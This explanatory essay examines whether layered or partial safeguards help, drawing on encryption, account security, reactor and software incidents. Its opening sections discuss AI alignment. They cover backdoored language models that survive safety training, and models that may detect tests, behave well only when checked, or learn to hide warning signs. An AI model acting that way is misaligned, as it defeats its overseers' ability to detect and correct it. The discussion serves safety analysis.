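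Another condition that threatens four techniques is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. The remaining two conditions are that AI systems collude with each other and that developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety. (In their text, Dung and Mai are harsher on two techniques than in their table. They write that iterated amplification may also be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and that extreme capabilities could defeat Scientist AI.)

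The three techniques at the top of the table are also the cheapest to use, but any of five conditions may make all of them fail. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering would complement each other well because they share only one weakness, although debate has at least as many weaknesses as human feedback. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice, and nobody has shown that it can be combined with representation engineering in an advanced system.

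The overlap is partly a result of how Dung and Mai chose the conditions. They deliberately concentrated on general ones that might affect many techniques and left out weaknesses specific to one technique, so a lot of overlap was inevitable. Each entry in their table is a judgement that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, without an estimate of how large that chance is or how likely the condition is to arise. The table is useful for finding pairs of techniques with different weaknesses, but it can't be used to calculate how often all the layers would fail. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory.

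Several layers failed together in a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted a "backdoor" in language models, which made the models misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in their instructions. Learning from human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against deliberately difficult inputs did not reliably remove it, even in combination. Because the researchers planted the backdoor on purpose, the experiment shows that these methods can all miss the same flaw, but it doesn't measure how often they will.

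### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, is more optimistic about layers. Its title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman doesn't expect developers to know in advance whether an attempt to align a model will succeed. He wants them to examine the model in many ways during training, such as by studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage and train the model again. They would also keep monitoring it after release.

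He grants that no single check would be reliable enough, but he expects that about half a dozen "largely-independent" checks would catch any dangerously misaligned model up to roughly the level of a human expert. Dung and Mai's results don't directly contradict this, because they studied techniques for making systems safe and left out most methods of testing and monitoring them. They thought those methods were promising as extra layers because the methods are so different from the techniques they studied.

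If the checks are independent, each one doesn't have to be very good. Six checks that each miss 46 percent of misaligned models would together miss only about 1 percent. But some models may be harder to catch than others, just as some inputs are harder for programs to handle correctly. If one misaligned model in twenty can tell a test from real use and behaves well in every test, the six checks will miss at least 5 percent, however good they are at catching the rest.

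Bowman's evidence is that, in a trial at Anthropic, several different methods had revealed hidden facts about a model. He adds that there were essentially no known cases of a model becoming misaligned by accident in a way that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because a model that had got past every check and not yet done anything noticeable wouldn't be a known case.

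He also warns that repeating the cycle until a model passes puts pressure on the checks. How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the checks miss 1 percent of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If one attempt in five produces a misaligned model, only about one in 400 of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 99 attempts in 100 produce a misaligned model, about half of the models that pass will be misaligned. Developers might not know which case they are in, but the number of failures is a clue. In the first case the first attempt usually passes, while in the second it takes about 50 attempts on average to get a pass.

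The 1 percent may also rise from one attempt to the next, because a change that removes a warning sign may only teach the model to hide it. Bowman thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might be able to repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through.

He proposes testing the checks together instead of assuming that they are independent. A team that knows exactly what the checks are would try to build a misaligned model that passes all of them. This is a better test than measuring each check separately and multiplying the results, because the team searches directly for models that every check misses. If the team succeeds, the developers learn which weaknesses their checks share. If it fails, they have only indirect evidence of safety, because the team didn't try many possible misaligned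 models.

Bowman doesn't extend his claim to systems far more capable than people. A system that was much better than any human at reasoning about AI safety might get past every check in a way no human team would have thought of. Half a dozen checks designed by people might then give no more protection than the amateur's twenty codes did.

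## The argument that a partial safeguard is better than nothing

People who have only imperfect safeguards often defend them by saying that they are better than nothing. They say it of cheap locks, low flood walls and unreliable checks on AI systems. It sounds too obvious to question, but the argument relies on five premises:

1. Without the safeguard, people would have no protection at all.
2. The safeguard reduces the harm in question.
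3. It doesn't damage another protection or add a new danger.
4. It doesn't lead people to expose themselves to more of the risk.
5. It doesn't displace something better.

If all five premises are true, people suffer less harm with the safeguard than without it. But the premises don't take the safeguard's price into account. A bicycle lock that costs 8 dollars a year and prevents 10 percent of thefts could satisfy all five, and in the earlier example it would cost its owner about 6 dollars a year more than it saved.

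Some safeguards create new dangers or make people careless. But many disputes about weak protection depend on what people would do without it, how much harm it prevents, and what they might have used instead.

### Encryption between strangers

*Problem and Applicability Statement for Better-Than-Nothing Security (BTNS)* (Touch, Black and Wang, 2008) describes a weaker way of using IPsec, a set of protocols that encrypt data as it crosses the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the document as RFC 5387 for information, not as a standard.

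Two computers that use IPsec normally have to prove their identities to each other first, using a secret given to both or certificates from an authority that both accept. Arranging this takes work and sometimes money, which may be why few people used IPsec unless they needed very high security. BTNS omits this proof, so two computers with no previous connection can agree on a key and start encrypting. Neither can verify who the other is, only that it is still "the entity with which I have been communicating on connection #23".

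Once the connection exists, an outsider can't read it, change it or insert anything into it. BTNS therefore stops an attack called a forged reset, in which an outsider sends a packet to make a computer close a connection. TLS, the encryption that websites use, doesn't prevent this, because the computer acts on the packet before TLS can check it.

BTNS doesn't protect the start of a connection. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who gets between the two computers at that moment can agree on a separate key with each, relay their messages, and read everything. He can also pretend to be the other computer and collect any password the user sends. He gets another chance when the computers renew their keys. But an attacker who arrives halfway through a long file transfer has to wait for the next renewal, so BTNS is most useful for long connections.

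A later login can reveal a man-in-the-middle attacker if the login method is mathematically tied to the connection's keys, because the login will fail. By then, the user's computer has already sent the attacker some login data, so Touch and colleagues rule out this combination for login methods that would give away a password or anything that would help an attacker work it out.

They also say that administrators should use BTNS only where the alternative is no security. This rule is fairly easy to follow in IPsec because administrators already keep a list of "bypass" entries, which let certain traffic through without encryption. An administrator who changes only those entries can be confident that she isn't replacing stronger security, because that traffic was previously unencrypted.

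It is harder to be confident about the internet as a whole. Engineers developed BTNS partly to protect the connections that the internet's main routers use to exchange information about where to send traffic. Forged resets could break these connections, and few routers had any authentication set up, so BTNS looked better than nothing. But the engineers responsible for routing chose other solutions, including one that requires sharing keys in advance, the inconvenience BTNS avoids. For operators willing to share keys, the alternative to BTNS was stronger protection.

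### Cleartext as the baseline

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014; RFC 7435) turns the idea into a general approach to designing protocols. Designers had long treated full protection as normal and anything less as a failure. If two computers couldn't prove their identities, a strict protocol did not connect them. Dukhovni observes that operators often responded by turning the protocol off and then sent all their traffic in cleartext (unencrypted). He therefore takes cleartext as the baseline and counts any protection beyond it as an improvement.

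An opportunistic protocol encrypts whenever both sides can, and uses cleartext if the other side can't. It also checks identities if it has a reliable way to do so. Users don't have to click through warnings about reduced security, but an administrator's stricter policy takes precedence. Software must never present encryption without an identity check as equivalent to encryption with one, either to users or in its logs.

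The ban on misrepresentation matters because a false label can change what people would otherwise have done. For example, a lawyer might send contracts by courier because she knows that email is insecure. If her email program shows a padlock whenever it encrypts, even if it hasn't checked who is at the other end, she may start emailing the contracts. The weak encryption is better than cleartext, but she would otherwise have used the courier, which may have been safer.

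Dukhovni also expects the baseline to change. Once nearly every computer that uses a protocol can encrypt, designers could require encryption and leave only the identity check optional.

### Email before and after

Dukhovni's main example is email. When one mail server connects to another, the receiving server can announce that it supports encryption, and the sending server replies with the command STARTTLS to begin it. If this doesn't work, the sending server normally delivers the message in cleartext.

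| Date | Share of mail from Gmail encrypted | Share of mail to Gmail encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 52 percent | 33 percent |
| April 2015 | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| 19 February 2025 | 98 percent | 99 percent |

The first two rows come from *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015), and the last comes from Google's *Email encryption in transit*. Google excludes spam from its figures and, according to its *Email Encryption FAQs*, counts message recipients, not connections between servers.

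Much of the early growth was sudden. In May 2014 the share of Gmail's outgoing mail that was encrypted rose from 47 to 71 percent in about three weeks, probably because Yahoo and Outlook had switched encryption on. Only weeks earlier, mail to those companies had been travelling in cleartext, so the alternative to partial protection was no encryption at all.

In October of that year, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73 percent to as low as 50, just after researchers disclosed a flaw in an old version of the encryption. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that administrators misconfigured their servers while trying to disable the old version. Because the protocol was opportunistic, the affected mail still arrived, but anyone along the route could read it. With a strict protocol, almost a quarter of Gmail's outgoing mail might have failed to arrive, and administrators would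 have heard about it quickly.

Attackers can also cause this failure. The servers negotiate in cleartext, so somebody who controls part of the route can garble the announcement or the command, and the servers then carry on without encryption. In April 2015 Durumeric and colleagues found 41,405 mail servers affected by this attack, which is called stripping. Those servers sent only a small share of all the mail reaching Gmail, but they sent 96 percent of the mail from Tunisia and between 20 and 26 percent of the mail from Iraq, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda and Lesotho.

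Some firewalls strip encryption so that they can inspect incoming mail for attacks. They replace the command that requests encryption with a row of X's, and the message then crosses the public internet in cleartext, just as it would if a spy had removed the command.

The 98 percent in the table therefore includes any message that a server encrypted but delivered to an impostor, so it is not the share of mail that is safe from interception. In 2015, servers hardly ever checked the identity of the server they were connected to. Durumeric and colleagues found that false directory entries had replaced Gmail's addresses with others and that some mail passed through these, though the highest share for any country was 0.08 percent, in Slovakia.

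Still, these attacks take more effort than listening, and they leave traces. Dukhovni had argued that anyone who stripped encryption on a large scale would probably be noticed, and the researchers did detect such stripping by scanning the internet from a single university. Such a scan would not detect a spy who only copies cleartext.

### How much harm text-message codes prevent

Opportunistic encryption reduces harm from people who only listen to traffic, but does little against people who interfere with it. Google has unusually detailed figures on a similar difference in the protection provided by the codes it sends by text message. Google may ask for such a code when a sign-in looks suspicious, so a thief who has only the password can't get in.

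In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues studied how well fourteen types of challenge stopped more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts. *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019) quotes Google's figures for text-message codes and for prompts on the owner's device.

| Type of attack | Stopped by a text-message code | Stopped by a prompt on the device |
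|---|---|---|
| Automated bots | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Bulk phishing | 96 percent | 99 percent |
| Targeted attacks | 76 percent | 90 percent |

Bots try stolen passwords on huge numbers of accounts. Bulk phishing lures many people to the same fake sign-in page. A targeted attacker chooses one person and can put more work into deceiving her. (Google (2019) also gives a figure of 66 percent for targeted attacks, but that is for adding a recovery phone number to an account, not for text-message codes.)

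Someone who faces only bots and bulk phishing gets nearly all the protection she could want from a code. A journalist who faces five targeted attacks in a year is much worse off. If each has a 24 percent chance of getting past the code, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.76^5 ≈ 75 percent

With prompts, it would be about 41 percent. These figures are rough because the attempts probably aren't independent. A person who sees through one trick may see through the next. The code still helps the journalist, but she would be wrong to consider it reliable. Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* reports that Google considered physical security keys the strongest protection against phishing.

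The percentages also describe the attackers of 2019 and earlier. A fake sign-in page can ask for the code as well as the password and pass both to the real site before the code expires. As more people use codes, criminals have more reason to build such pages, so 96 percent may now be too high for bulk phishing.

Codes also cause trouble for legitimate users. In one experiment, 38 percent of users didn't have their phone available when Google asked for a code. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52 percent of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, although 97 percent got into their accounts within a short period. Google avoids most of this trouble by challenging only suspicious sign-ins, but then a thief whose sign-in looks normal never has to enter a code.

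### A large improvement in a tiny chance

Codes protect each account separately, so every theft they stop is a gain. But Yudkowsky argues in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) that when a system's success depends on many things going right together, even a large improvement may hardly change the outcome.

In the sequel, an investor, Amber, has backed a company that plans to fly drones around poor countries, buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, isn't worried that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips. Amber thinks raising the chance of a secure system from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

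Coral answers that extra work usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If her tips made his odds five times better, they would be 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005 percent. She says a project with a 15 percent chance would be a much better place to look for improvements. Making its odds five times better would raise its chance to about 47 percent.

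The curve in the title is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *p* is the chance of success and *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. Increasing *x* by 1 always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. From −7 to −6, this raises the chance of success from 0.09 to 0.25 percent, a gain of about 0.16 percentage points. From −0.5 to 0.5, it raises the chance from 38 to 62 percent, a gain of about 24 points. The same multiplication is worth more than 150 times as much in the middle of the curve.

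A system with many holes behaves similarly, though its curve has a different shape. Suppose the drones' software has ten holes, thieves have a 50 percent chance of finding each one, and finding any one would ruin the company. The company survives with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Repairing the first hole raises this only to 0.2 percent, but repairing the last one raises it from 50 to 100 percent.

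This reasoning doesn't apply if the company can absorb some losses. One reader of the dialogue, who had worked for a consultancy that helps firms prevent identity theft, points out that banks lose money to fraud every year, take moderate precautions, and treat the losses as a small part of their costs. Coral seems to accept this. She asks whether each drone carries only a little cash and whether the company could refund every customer for a day's losses. Such an arrangement would cap the loss and make the tips less important, but Amber says the company doesn't have one.

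Another commenter doubts Coral's odds and asks whether she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. If there is a 1 percent chance that she has misjudged Topaz and his chance of success is really 15 percent, that alone makes her tips worth 0.32 percentage points, about 800 times her own estimate. If a secure system were worth 100 million dollars, the expected value of the tips would be about 320,000 dollars instead of 400. As with the physicists' arguments about colliders, the chance of being wrong about the odds matters more than the odds themselves. Coral's argument justifies low expectations for the tips, but it is a weak reason not to spend an afternoon giving them.

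The same commenter objects to her mockery of websites that require passwords to mix capital letters, small letters and numbers. In the commenter's view, critics sneer at companies for taking a basic step to help people choose better passwords, but ignore the many companies that do nothing. This is a fair complaint about incentives. If critics compare every attempt with the best possible one and ignore companies that don't try, a company can avoid criticism most easily by doing nothing.

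But the complaint doesn't show that the password rule reduces harm. "Password1!" satisfies it and is easy to guess. The commenter suggests that the rule mainly stops friends and relatives from guessing a password that is just a dog's name, which would be a benefit, though probably a modest one. Another reader replied that what matters is whether companies could easily do much better. If a better rule would be no harder to adopt, comparing the present one with no rule makes it look better than it should.

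### What a weak safeguard may displace

A weak safeguard can do more harm than good if people adopt it in place of a strong one. Suppose a hundred companies each run a mail server. Without a weak option, 20 would install strong encryption with identity checks and 80 would install nothing. With a weak option, 70 of the 80 would adopt it, but so would 5 of the 20. If both types of encryption stop eavesdroppers, the number of companies safe from eavesdropping rises from 20 to 90. If only the strong type stops active attackers, the number safe from active attack falls from 20 to 15. Because 70 companies gain protection from eavesdropping and 5 lose protection from active attack, the weak option is worthwhile unless an active attack does more than 14 times as much expected harm to a company as eavesdropping.

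Coral worries about displacement too. She could make her advice so mild that it barely burdened Topaz, and Amber would feel she had dealt with the problem while the drones stayed insecure. If Amber's friends instead financed a rival company with another careless leader, a careful company would find it even harder to reach the market first.

Some evidence suggests that opportunistic encryption held back stronger protection for email. In 2015, popular mail software and providers generally didn't check certificates. Durumeric and colleagues note that this left server operators with little incentive to buy and maintain valid ones. Only 0.6 percent of the domains the researchers surveyed let a sender be sure that no active attacker had intercepted the connection.

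But a server that never encrypts gives its owner even less reason to buy a certificate. Anyone who claims that the weak protection caused a delay would have to show that a strict system was a realistic alternative. Durumeric and colleagues thought that providers couldn't insist on encryption until almost every server supported it, because they would lose mail. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) saw no way to enforce encryption at all, since nobody controls all the world's mail servers.

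The evidence that opportunistic encryption helped make required encryption practical is somewhat stronger. As more servers become able to encrypt, a provider loses less mail by requiring it. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes a newer standard that lets a provider publish a policy requiring encryption for mail sent to it. A sending server that follows the policy won't fall back to cleartext when somebody strips the command. In a talk about the 2015 study, Durumeric described a Gmail feature that marks unencrypted messages, which gives users a reason to complain to providers that don't encrypt.

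But this progress was slow. STARTTLS dates from 2002, and thirteen years later 40 percent of the mail reaching Gmail was still unencrypted. The extra negotiation also introduced vulnerabilities, according to FOSDEM's *Security of STARTTLS in the E-Mail Context*. There is no way to test whether a stricter rule would have worked faster over those years. The web offers a rough comparison, because browsers require valid certificates for encrypted pages. Dukhovni says that some site administrators responded by offering their pages only in cleartext.

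Even at 98 percent encryption, Gmail can't simply refuse to send unencrypted mail. On 19 February 2025, practically none of its messages to softbank.jp, a Japanese domain, were encrypted, so refusing would have cut off the people who use those addresses. Letting each provider decide whether to require encryption for its own incoming mail avoids this problem, because a provider that can't encrypt won't publish a policy requiring it.

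### Two opposite mistakes

The economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which people compare a real arrangement with an ideal one and reject the real one because it falls short. An administrator makes this mistake if she turns off opportunistic encryption because it doesn't stop active attackers, when her server's only alternative is to send cleartext.

In their theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't hold, satisfying more of the others may make things worse. For example, a paint factory with no competitors might keep its price high and make 100 tonnes a year, while a competitive industry would make 200. Each extra tonne benefits buyers by 500 dollars more than it costs to make, but does 800 dollars' worth of damage by polluting a river. If nobody can make the industry stop polluting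 or pay for the damage, introducing competition leaves society 30,000 dollars a year worse off, even though an ideal economy would have both competition and a clean river.

The firewalls that strip encryption from email raise the same difficulty. Ideally, servers would encrypt all mail and have no flaws that a malicious message could exploit. Real servers do have flaws, and some organisations rely on a firewall to detect attacks in incoming mail. If such an organisation turns on encryption without changing anything else, the firewall can no longer read the mail, and attacks it used to stop may reach the server. The organisation is then closer to the ideal in one respect but may be less safe. Durumeric and colleagues recommend firewalls that decrypt each message, inspect it and re-encrypt it before passing it on, which keeps both protections.

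## Safeguards that add dangers of their own

A safeguard can damage another protection or add a new danger, as when encryption keeps a mail firewall from inspecting messages. A safeguard is itself a part, a program, a rule or a group of people, and each of these can go wrong in its own way.

### A loose plate in a reactor

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor near Detroit that used liquid sodium as its coolant. Late in the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’* (2016), engineers added conical guides beneath the core that directed sodium up into it. If the fuel ever melted, the guides would also spread it out, making it less likely to collect into a mass that could sustain a chain reaction. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, describes a thin zirconium liner that protected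 the guides from the heat of molten fuel.

On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went off while operators were raising the reactor's power, and the operators shut it down by hand. Some of the zirconium had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that two fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) lost about 97 percent of their coolant flow. Nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about 25 percent of the other melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi*, the accident caused no abnormal release of radiation, but the reactor didn't restart for three years and nine months.

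The liner could help only in a meltdown, but it sat in the sodium through years of ordinary operation. A part like this has to be extremely reliable in normal use, because normal use makes up almost all of its life.

The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2022) writes that the operators had already seen abnormal temperatures and suspected a blockage, so they rearranged some assemblies and restarted the reactor. He concludes that designers should make coolant inlets hard to block, keep anything that can break off out of the core, and install instruments that detect a blockage early. According to a letter published by the NRC, one of the repairs was to fit flow guards at the inlets of all the assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core. These guards may well have made the reactor safer, but they were also new parts in the path of the coolant.

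### One update, 8.5 million computers

The liner could damage only one reactor, while a program that protects millions of computers can stop all of them on the same morning. CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors business computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early as the computer starts, to catch malicious software that also starts early. Windows can close an ordinary program that tries to read memory it shouldn't, but the same error in kernel code crashes the whole computer.

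CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather information on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services.

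CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns the company sends out. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that supplied the values provided only 20. This did no harm at first, because every pattern had a wildcard in its last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. But one of the patterns sent out in July had a specific entry in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed the computer.

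Several checks missed the mistake because they shared a weakness, as layers of protection often do. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. Another program checked each update before release but also assumed that Falcon would receive 21 values. Falcon itself had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list.

The company also released the update to all customers at once. If it had started with 1 percent of the affected machines and watched them before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The same limit would have applied to any mistake that caused visible problems quickly. Releasing in stages means the last customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, but a few hours' delay seems minor compared with this outage. CrowdStrike has since added stages and the missing checks, and lets customers choose when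 and where to install such updates.

This is the company's own account, but it is unflattering and includes crash data that other engineers can examine. It leaves out a problem that no single customer could see. A hospital might keep a second booking system in case the first fails, but if both run Falcon, the same update can stop both, even though Falcon may have been a sensible purchase for each.

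### Products that read encrypted web traffic

Computer owners could see that Falcon's update had stopped their machines, but a safeguard can also weaken another one without anybody noticing. Many companies inspect their employees' encrypted web traffic for malicious software, and some antivirus programs do the same on home computers. The product intercepts the browser's encrypted connection, decrypts and reads the contents, and opens a second encrypted connection to the website.

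Normally the browser would reject this as a man-in-the-middle attack. To prevent that, the product or an administrator adds a new authority to the browser's list of trusted certificate authorities, and the product then issues its own certificate for every site. The browser can no longer check the real site's certificate, so the user depends on the product to do it.

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how well the products did this job in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). A browser normally sends a website its name and version, and each browser starts an encrypted connection in its own way. If the name sent is Firefox but the connection starts in a way that Firefox never does, something has probably intercepted it. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections and graded the security of the intercepted ones against what the browser would have offered.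 The last column below is the previous two multiplied together.

| Place of measurement | Share of connections intercepted | Share of those that became less secure | Less secure, as a share of all connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0 percent | 97 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2 percent | 32 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites (US traffic) | 10.9 percent | 54 percent | 5.9 percent |

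Some of the damage was severe. Between 10 and 40 percent of the intercepted connections offered to use encryption that experts already knew how to break, so an attacker on the route could have decrypted them. The products did modestly improve security for some older browsers.

The harm was avoidable. The researchers also tested products directly, and 11 of 12 corporate devices exposed connections to known attacks in their default settings. The twelfth copied the browser's own choice of encryption methods, and two of the 20 products for personal computers also avoided weakening the connection. Bursztein, one of the researchers, points out in the summary *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that interception is not always malicious. Much of the danger came from carelessness, such as including encryption software that was years out of date.

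A mail firewall that re-encrypts what it has inspected therefore keeps both protections only if the new encryption is as strong as the old. The study measured only the harm that inspection adds, not how many attacks the products block, so a company with careless employees and a well-designed product may still be safer with inspection. The data are from 2015 and 2016, so the percentages are weak evidence about products on sale now.

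### Forced password changes

People may respond to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. Many organisations have made users change their passwords every few months so that a thief who has stolen one is eventually locked out. If users make only small changes to their old passwords, the thief may easily guess the new one.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this on old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They recovered as many of the passwords as they could from stored hashes, then wrote a program that tried small changes to one of a user's old passwords, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, adding an exclamation mark or moving a block of digits to the front. Their largest search combined up to three changes from a list of 534.

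In 41 percent of the accounts, the program found a later password in under three seconds on average. That speed requires an offline attack, in which the thief can test guesses on his own computer, for example against a stolen encrypted file. A thief who has to type guesses into a login page gets only a few attempts. With a shorter list of changes, the program still found the password in 17 percent of accounts, taking fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded. Users who had made small changes before tended to do so again, and the offline attack succeeded on 63 percent of their accounts.

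Users with stronger passwords were not reliably safer. When Zhang and colleagues divided accounts into five groups by estimated password strength, their largest search succeeded on 54 percent of accounts in the weakest group, 22 percent in the next weakest, and 40 percent in the strongest. They suggest that people who have put effort into a good password may not want to do it again three months later.

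The 41 percent is probably a little too high for accounts in general, because the researchers had to leave out accounts whose passwords they couldn't recover. They studied 7,752 of 10,374 accounts. If the program would have failed on all the others, the overall figure would be about 31 percent.

The study also shows that forced changes often worked, since the program failed in 59 percent of the accounts it was tried on. The evidence that forced changes do harm is weaker. Other researchers have reported that frequent changes lead people to write passwords down or pick simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether people pick simpler passwords, because they had no comparable passwords from a system without the rule. They still thought it might be right to drop forced changes because users disliked them so much, perhaps in return for requiring much stronger passwords.

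The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, forbid organisations that follow them from requiring periodic password changes, but require a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. This keeps the change where it does most good, but gives up some protection against undetected thieves, which was the original reason for periodic changes. A password that is a user's only protection must have at least 15 characters. The guidelines also forbid rules that require a mix of character types, which "Password1!" would satisfy.

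### More guards, less security

Adding people can also weaken a safeguard. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan considers whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure, and describes three ways extra protection can backfire.

One is a common-mode failure, in which the addition causes the other layers to fail. An extra guard might help thieves get past the rest. Suppose outsiders try to rob a site once in 100 years, each guard independently has an even chance of stopping them, and each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a successful theft himself. With *n* guards, the yearly chance of a theft is about

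0.01 × 0.5^*n* + 0.0001 × *n*

The risk is 0.51 percent with one guard and falls to about 0.08 percent with six. After that, each new guard adds more risk than he removes, and with twenty guards the risk is 0.2 percent.

Sagan calls the second mechanism social shirking. People may take less care because they expect a colleague to catch whatever they miss. For example, an inspector who works alone might find 90 percent of defects and miss 10 percent. If a second inspector joins her and both relax until each finds only 60 percent, together they miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), even if their mistakes are independent. The pair does better than she did alone only if each still finds more than about 68 percent.

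When a group shares responsibility for preventing mistakes, its members may all fail to act. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of an American radar aircraft was monitoring the area, but no one on board intervened. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational researcher Scott Snook attributes this partly to how widely responsibility was spread among the crew.

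Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels better protected takes more risk. For instance, a site with more guards might store more dangerous material.

None of the three means that extra guards usually make a site less secure. In the example with thieves, the second, third and fourth guards are all well worth having. Sagan's argument gives managers a reason to estimate how often an addition will cause trouble and to check whether existing staff change how they work.

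### Does safety equipment cause accidents?

Charles Perrow made a broader argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which also discusses Fermi 1. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee and are tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. A new safety device adds parts and connections, so it can make the system harder to understand and create accidents that weren't possible before.

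The number of connections in a system can grow faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Adding ten safety devices raises the number of pairs to 5,995, so 10 percent more parts create about 21 percent more pairs. But most pairs never interact, and some devices remove interactions, as when a fuse stops a fault in one appliance from overheating the wires that serve the others.

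Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts describe flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Many people watch each landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and duty to stop it if he sees a danger. Because each watcher is personally responsible, adding another is less likely to make people shirk. On this view, organisations can manage extra layers safely if they train constantly and encourage people to report mistakes.

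Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the US base at Thule, Greenland. Bombers flew there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders who lost contact with it could tell a broken communication link from an attack. If this backup aircraft had hit the radar and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have thought that a war had begun.

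Each side's evidence depends heavily on which cases it chose. Perrow and Sagan looked for accidents and near misses, while the Berkeley group looked for organisations with good records. Neither set of cases can show how often a new safety device raises the total number of accidents. Airliners are complex, tightly coupled and full of safety equipment, yet fatal accidents are very rare, so the equipment can't generally do more harm than good. Perrow's narrower point, that new devices bring new ways to fail, still holds for Fermi 1 and Falcon, but whether those failures outweigh the benefit has to be worked out for each device.

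### Estimating the net effect

The calculation subtracts the harm a safeguard adds from the harm it prevents:

net benefit per year = (accidents per year without it × share it prevents × harm per accident) − (failures it causes per year × harm per failure)

Suppose a chemical factory has a tank that would burst once in 10,000 years, causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. An automatic valve that empties the tank when the pressure gets too high would prevent 90 percent of bursts, saving $45,000 a year. But the valve also opens by mistake once every five years, ruining a batch and stopping production, which costs $300,000 each time, or $60,000 a year. The valve therefore leaves the factory $15,000 a year worse off, even if the valve itself is free.

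The table compares three ways of improving it, before counting what they cost.

| Version of the valve | Harm prevented per year | Harm added per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | $45,000 | $60,000 | −$15,000 |
| Prevents every burst | $50,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
| Opens by mistake half as often | $45,000 | $30,000 | +$15,000 |
| Opens only if two of three sensors agree | about $48,600 | about $700 | about +$47,900 |

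Halving the valve's mistakes in normal operation would be enough to justify it, but making it perfect in an emergency would not. An engineer who tested it only by raising the pressure in a tank would learn nothing about how often it makes mistakes in normal operation, which determines whether it is justified.

The figures in the last row depend on three assumptions: a faulty sensor causes every mistaken opening and every missed burst, sensors fail independently, and staff replace a faulty sensor within a week. The valve then opens by mistake only if two sensors go wrong in the same week, which happens about once in 430 years. It misses 2.8 percent of bursts instead of 10 percent, according to the majority-vote formula. Adding parts reduces both types of failure here, contrary to a simple reading of Perrow.

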